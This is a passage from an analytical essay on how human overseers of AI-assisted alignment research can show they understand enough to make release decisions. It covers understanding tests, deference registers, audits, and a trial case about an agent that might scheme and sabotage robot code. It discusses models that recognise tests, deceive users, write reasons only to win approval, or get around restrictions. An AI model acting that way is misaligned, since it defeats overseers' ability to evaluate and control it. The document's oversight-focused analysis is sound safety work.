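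How far this applies to alignment research depends on what developers delegate. In Anthropic's August study, people still judged the results, as they do when they use a statistics program. They would stop judging them if agents also chose the benchmarks and decided which scores to discard.

The objection is still right that people can safely lose some skills. Heidari and Mohseni ask whether a practice moves the community towards or away from being able to explain, contest and carry on its work, and the answer depends on which skill is lost. A researcher who has never calculated a margin of error by hand can still see that 3,000 tests made by rewording 30 situations are not 3,000 independent tests, but one who has never seen her own test go wrong may not think to ask whether the model recognised the test. If Carla is training a successor, she can safely leave the arithmetic to the agents,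 but she should have her successor design some of the tests and find out for herself why they go wrong.

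## How much understanding an overseer needs and how it could be tested

After a year of designing tests, Carla's successor may still be unable to judge them, and asking him won't be enough for Carla to find out. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty work without any visible sign of failure. People often missed the faults while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and some misread evidence of a fault.

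How much he needs to understand depends on which acts of oversight he will have to perform.

### From approving to correcting

Lumbroso (2026) points out in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that a person can approve or reject everything an agent produces without understanding any of it. He defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been given whatever the content was. To rule this out, he wants overseers to state, for every consequential decision, the condition under which they would have decided the other way. "I approved the release because the model couldn't recognise the tests, and I would have refused if it could" meets this standard, but "I approved it because the report was thorough" does not. To state such a condition, an overseer has to know which claims her decision depends on, but she doesn't have to be able to show that they are true.

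To check an agent's work, an overseer has to know what the output ought to match. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people judged whether an agent had completed a task. The agent was supposed to leave old reviews out of a spreadsheet but had failed to do so. Of the ten people who looked only at the agent's output, one judged correctly. Of the 23 who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the original instructions, 17 did. People chose how to check, so those who compared sources may have done better because they were more careful. But the result fits the conclusion of *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

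*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) sets out what people in different jobs need to know about an AI agent. An operator needs to know what it is doing now, whether it is still within its authority and how to intervene. Someone responding to an incident has to reconstruct what happened and know what she can still do about it. An executive needs to know which unknowns the company is accepting. If the retrained model starts deceiving users, the person who withdraws it needs to know only that it is deceiving them and how to withdraw it, while the person who retrains it needs to know why it is deceiving them. Holding both to Carla's standard would be wasteful.

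### Four things to understand

Barrett and colleagues have worked out a method for showing whether a particular person understands enough for a particular decision. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, had sketched it in *Understanding: reframing automation and assurance* (2026), where he took his account of understanding from Elgin and generalised a principle of British nuclear regulation into the requirement that decision makers understand the risks they accept. The method covers four objects of understanding:

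- **The safety justification:** the claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe.
- **The system in context:** what the system is, and the surroundings in which people will use it.
- **The decision:** what it is for, and what follows if it is wrong.
- **The choice of decision:** why people are deciding this and not something else.

The choice of decision has to be right for the other three to help, because someone who understands them perfectly may still be answering the wrong question. For example, a developer who considers only whether to release the retrained model to everyone may never ask whether to try it on a few users first.

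Experts write down the case for the decision, and people then examine the written case in four ways.

| Test | What people ask | An example from the honesty report |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coherence | Does the argument hang together and survive attempts to break it? | Do the agents call their tests varied in one place and describe 30 reworded situations in another? |
| Tethering | Does the argument rest on evidence whose origin people can trust? | Do the transcripts come from a log that the agents can't edit? |
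| Useful falsehoods | Are the simplifications true enough for this decision? | Is "removes deception" close enough to the truth for a release to everyone? |
| External coherence | Does the case agree with what people know from elsewhere, and does it explain any surprises? | Has another developer found that the method fails on larger models? |

Coherence can also be a bad sign, because writers can achieve it by leaving out awkward facts or by drawing the boundary of the system so that the problems fall outside it. Barrett and colleagues therefore want reviewers to look for dissenting views that the writers have smoothed over.

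The decision maker then writes a personal statement claiming that she understands the case well enough to decide. For each of the four objects, she has to show that she can explain it in her own words, reason from the evidence to the main claims, predict what would follow if something changed, challenge the case by finding its weaknesses, and revise it by saying what the case would need to support the decision. Hills's list has nothing quite like challenging or revising. Hills was describing someone who understands why a true claim is true, but an overseer also has to find out whether the claim is true.

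### Grasping a part or deferring to someone who does

No decision maker can do all this for every part of a long case. Barrett and colleagues have her mark whether she has direct grasp of each part or relies on warranted deference. She has direct grasp of a part if she can reconstruct, explain and defend it herself. If she can't, she may defer, provided she knows what the part contributes to the case and can give good grounds for trusting the people who do grasp it.

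Hardwig's layperson also defers with good reason, but here she has to write the reason down so that somebody can question it. This matters most in long chains of deferral, such as when a chief executive defers to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how anyone could show that such deference is justified. At the least, the last person in the chain should grasp the part directly. If the engineers had deferred to the AI agents, everyone above them could name someone they trusted, but nobody would understand the part. An auditor could discover this by tracing each chain to its last person.

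The decision maker also keeps a list of what she doesn't understand and notes whether her decision depends on each item. If it doesn't, she can leave the gap alone. Otherwise she has to close the gap, defer to a source she has good reason to trust, or decline to decide.

### Part of a statement for the honesty report

Suppose Ben has to decide whether to release the retrained model to all users, with Carla advising him. Part of his register might look like this:

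| Part of the case | How well Ben grasps it | Does the decision depend on it? | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agents thought of the method | Not at all | No | Records the gap and moves on |
| How the readings of the model's internal activity work | Their role only | Yes | Defers to Carla, who has tried such readings on models with planted faults |
| Whether the model can recognise the tests | Partly | Yes | Asks for a new experiment before he decides |

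An examiner could then question the overseer about the safety justification, using the kinds of questions that Barrett and colleagues devised. The overseer would have to answer without using AI.

| Ability | Question | An answer that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Why are the tests evidence that the model is honest? | "The agents ran several thousand, and it almost never lied." |
| Reason | Which claim could you drop without changing your decision, and which could you not? | "I would need all of them, because they support one another." |
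| Predict | Suppose the readings of internal activity turn out to come from the wrong copy. What happens to the argument? | "Not much, because the tests still show almost no lying." |
| Challenge | How could every sentence in the report be true and the model still deceive its users? | "The agents could have invented the transcripts." |
| Revise | If the report can't support a release to everyone, what could it support, and what would you need to go further? | "We would run the same tests again with a larger sample." |

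Most of these answers would pass in an ordinary meeting. Without the readings, the tests would still show almost no lying, but the argument would lose the part it most needed, the only evidence in the report that might distinguish an honest model from one that recognises tests. It is fine that Ben deferred to Carla on how the readings work, but he still has to know what they are for. His answer about invented transcripts misses the point of the question, because the report would then contain false sentences. He could have said that a model can mislead people using only true sentences.

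### Two trials in which nobody took the tests

Four people spent twelve weeks trying out the method, with help from a team leader and from Bloomfield. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the software for its robots, which share a workspace with people. The team had to consider whether the agent might scheme and sabotage the code.

The team hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's published case that its model lacked the ability to scheme its way to severe harm. But that case relied on Google's own oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model. The team also took it to cover only harms above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. They responded by adding controls, such as physical limits on the robots that no software could override. They also limited RobotCorp's decision to whether to keep paying for safety work, leaving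 deployment for later.

Comparing the case with official British guidance on disloyal employees turned up risks the team had missed, including an agent that influences the company's staff. Writing the personal statements also exposed gaps in understanding among people who had helped build the case. The case's target was a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months. One team member wrote that they did not understand at all where that number came from, though the decision depended on it.

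For their second trial, the team chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI with current techniques would cause human extinction. The team sketched the book's argument as a case for a treaty and found the four objects useful even for a system that doesn't exist yet. For instance, when they asked about the choice of decision, they saw that the argument leaves out catastrophes caused by weaker AI. They ran out of time to write a personal statement.

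The trials show that the method helps people build a better case, but not that it measures understanding, because nobody took the tests and the people who wrote them were not real decision makers. Barrett and colleagues report tests for all 20 combinations of object and ability, but their appendix has none for revising the safety justification. The appendix also lets decision makers grade some of their own predictions, which is a poor idea given how confident people are even when they have missed faults.

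Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment in which they give the tests to a few hundred reviewers and then ask them to judge reports, half of which contain planted flaws. If the reviewers who passed caught no more flaws than those who failed, companies would have no reason to use the tests.

### Findings that nobody can explain yet

A personal statement covers one decision maker, but Heidari and Mohseni want a record of what anybody understands. They call a finding verified when people have checked it by methods their community accepts, and understood when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. They propose four rules for findings that are verified but not understood:

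1. **Labelling.** Authors who report a result found by AI state whether any human can explain why it holds.
2. **Dependence.** Authors whose argument relies on a finding that nobody understands say so.
3. **Building understanding.** Explaining a verified finding counts as research, so funders pay for it and institutions give credit for it.
4. **Priority.** People first try to explain findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that bear on what people should pursue.

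Suppose AI agents invent a detector that uses a model's internal activity to tell whether the model believes what it is saying. The detector is right 98% of the time on models trained to lie about known facts, but nobody can say what it responds to. The agents use it in three studies of a new model, and a safety assessment relies on those three studies and nine others that people understand.

Under the labelling rule, the detector's developers would admit that nobody can explain it. Under the dependence rule, the three studies and the assessment would carry the same warning. Without that warning, an overseer might count twelve separate reasons for confidence when three of them would fail together. The company would also pay someone to find out whether the detector responds to lies or only to something odd about the training prompts. They would do this before anyone tried to explain the three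 studies, which all depend on the detector.

The word "verified" could still mislead the overseer, because people checked the lie detector only on lies they had trained into models. A label should therefore give the conditions of the check as well as its result.

Heidari and Mohseni let people act on verified findings before anyone understands them, as doctors do when they prescribe lithium. Barrett and colleagues are stricter. If the release depends on the detector, the decision maker has a gap in her understanding that she can't close, and she can't defer to anyone else because nobody understands the detector. For releasing a powerful model, the stricter rule seems better. She could apply it by removing the three studies from the assessment and asking whether she would still release the model based on the other nine.

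### Whether there is time for this

Four people worked for twelve weeks on a case for an imaginary company and did not finish it. A developer that releases a new model every few months will be reluctant to put that much work into each one.

Some of the burden is avoidable. When the RobotCorp team found a serious problem in one line of argument, they stopped developing it and looked for another. For everyday research, Bodkin and colleagues suggest testing only a sample. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without AI, as in a thesis defence. If they failed, they would have to stop developing that work, and the company couldn't release anything that depended on it until they had fixed the problem.

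Auditing a random sample of projects is a good way to detect a widespread loss of understanding. If nobody understands 20% of a company's projects, auditors who examine 15 at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one that nobody understands (1 − 0.8^15). But if a company has 1,000 projects and only one is dangerously misunderstood, the same auditors have a 1.5% chance of picking it. Companies make far fewer release decisions than they have projects, so they can test the people responsible for each one.

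Bodkin and colleagues also vary how much people have to explain. They expect people to understand a project's design thoroughly and know its findings well, but to understand the causes of a model's behaviour only as well as the industry in general does. This standard is realistic for most AI development, but in alignment research it would mean that people would not have to explain why a model stopped lying, which may be the whole point of the project.

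If there isn't time to understand enough for a decision, making a smaller decision is usually better than lowering the standard of understanding. Ben might not understand enough by Friday to release the model to everyone, but he might well understand enough to give it to 200 volunteers.

### Coached answers

Once companies know what examiners ask, they will prepare their staff for it. Barrett and colleagues guard against this by having an expert devise changes to the case and keep them secret until the test. In one of their tests, a decision maker makes predictions about six such changes and passes if at least five predictions are right or well reasoned. The reasoning matters because someone who guessed whether the conclusion still held after each change would get at least five right about 11% of the time (7/64). With twelve changes and a pass mark of ten, a guesser would pass about 2% of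 the time.

Lumbroso has a similar test for the reasons AI agents give. A reader sees only an agent's written reasons and predicts what the agent would have decided if one detail of the task had been different. To check the prediction, someone changes that detail and reruns the model without showing it the earlier reasons. If the agent wrote its reasons only to win approval, they are likely to be a poor guide to what it does.

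Nobody can rerun a person like this, but an examiner can choose the questions after Ben has handed in his statement. If he has practised on hundreds of varied cases and can handle new ones, the coaching has probably taught him something. The coaching is more worrying if it came from the AI that wrote the report. That AI wouldn't have prepared him for a question about an assumption it had missed, and an examiner who had prepared with the same AI wouldn't think to ask about it.

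Tests like these may also favour articulate people. An experienced red-teamer who senses that something is wrong but can't explain why might do badly in an oral examination. Barrett and colleagues partly allow for this by having decision makers record any unease about the case. Unease that survives investigation counts as an objection, even if nobody could put it into words at first.

### Results that no human could grasp

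Some results may be too hard for anyone to understand, however long they have. A register would list such a result as one the decision maker doesn't grasp at all. She could still rely on a theorem if a machine had checked its proof. But she has no such checker for an argument that a model is safe, and if nobody understands the argument, she can't defer to someone who does.

Barrett and colleagues think it may be useful for an overseer to know that she can't understand an advanced AI. If she knows she can't predict what a model will do, she can try to base the decision on something else. The RobotCorp team relied on the robots' physical limits, which an engineer can understand without knowing anything about the agent that writes the code. Similarly, Ana could release a model that nobody understands if it had no access to anything it could use to do serious harm.

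This works only as long as the model can't get around the restrictions, and somebody has to understand them well enough to judge whether it can. If nobody can judge that either, the decision maker should record her understanding as insufficient and not release the model.
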